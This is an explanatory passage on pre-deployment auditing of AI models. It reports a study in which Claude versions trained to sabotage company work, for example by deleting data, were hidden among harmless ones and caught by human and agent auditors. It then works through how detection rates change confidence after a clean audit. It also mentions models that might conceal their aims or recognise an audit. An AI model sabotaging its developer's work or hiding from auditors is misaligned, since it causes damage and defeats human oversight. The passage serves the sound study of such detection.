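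Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this for a simplified version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor, working with an automated agent that tested the models' behaviour, correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these got lost among thousands of other transcripts.

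Finding all three saboteurs is encouraging, but an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still do so about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch ones that were.

To see why the detection rate matters, suppose that people think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain problem. The audit finds a share d of such problems and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has the problem is

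0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

| Share of problems found | Example | Chance of a problem after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A tool that can't detect the problem | 10% |
| 15% | One agent with an NLA in the hidden-objective game | 8.6% |
| 42% | Pooled agents in the 2025 version of that game | 6.1% |
| 58% | An agent with the best tool in AuditBench | 4.5% |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 1.1% |
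| 99% | Hypothetical | 0.1% |

Without a measured detection rate, people might treat any clean audit as if it belonged in the bottom row. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 99% of problems, researchers would have to plant 299 separate problems and find every one.

Even that result would apply only to problems like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of its representations. A problem that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. Treutlein and colleagues want to repeat their test with subtler sabotage, and with models that conceal their aims or recognise an audit.
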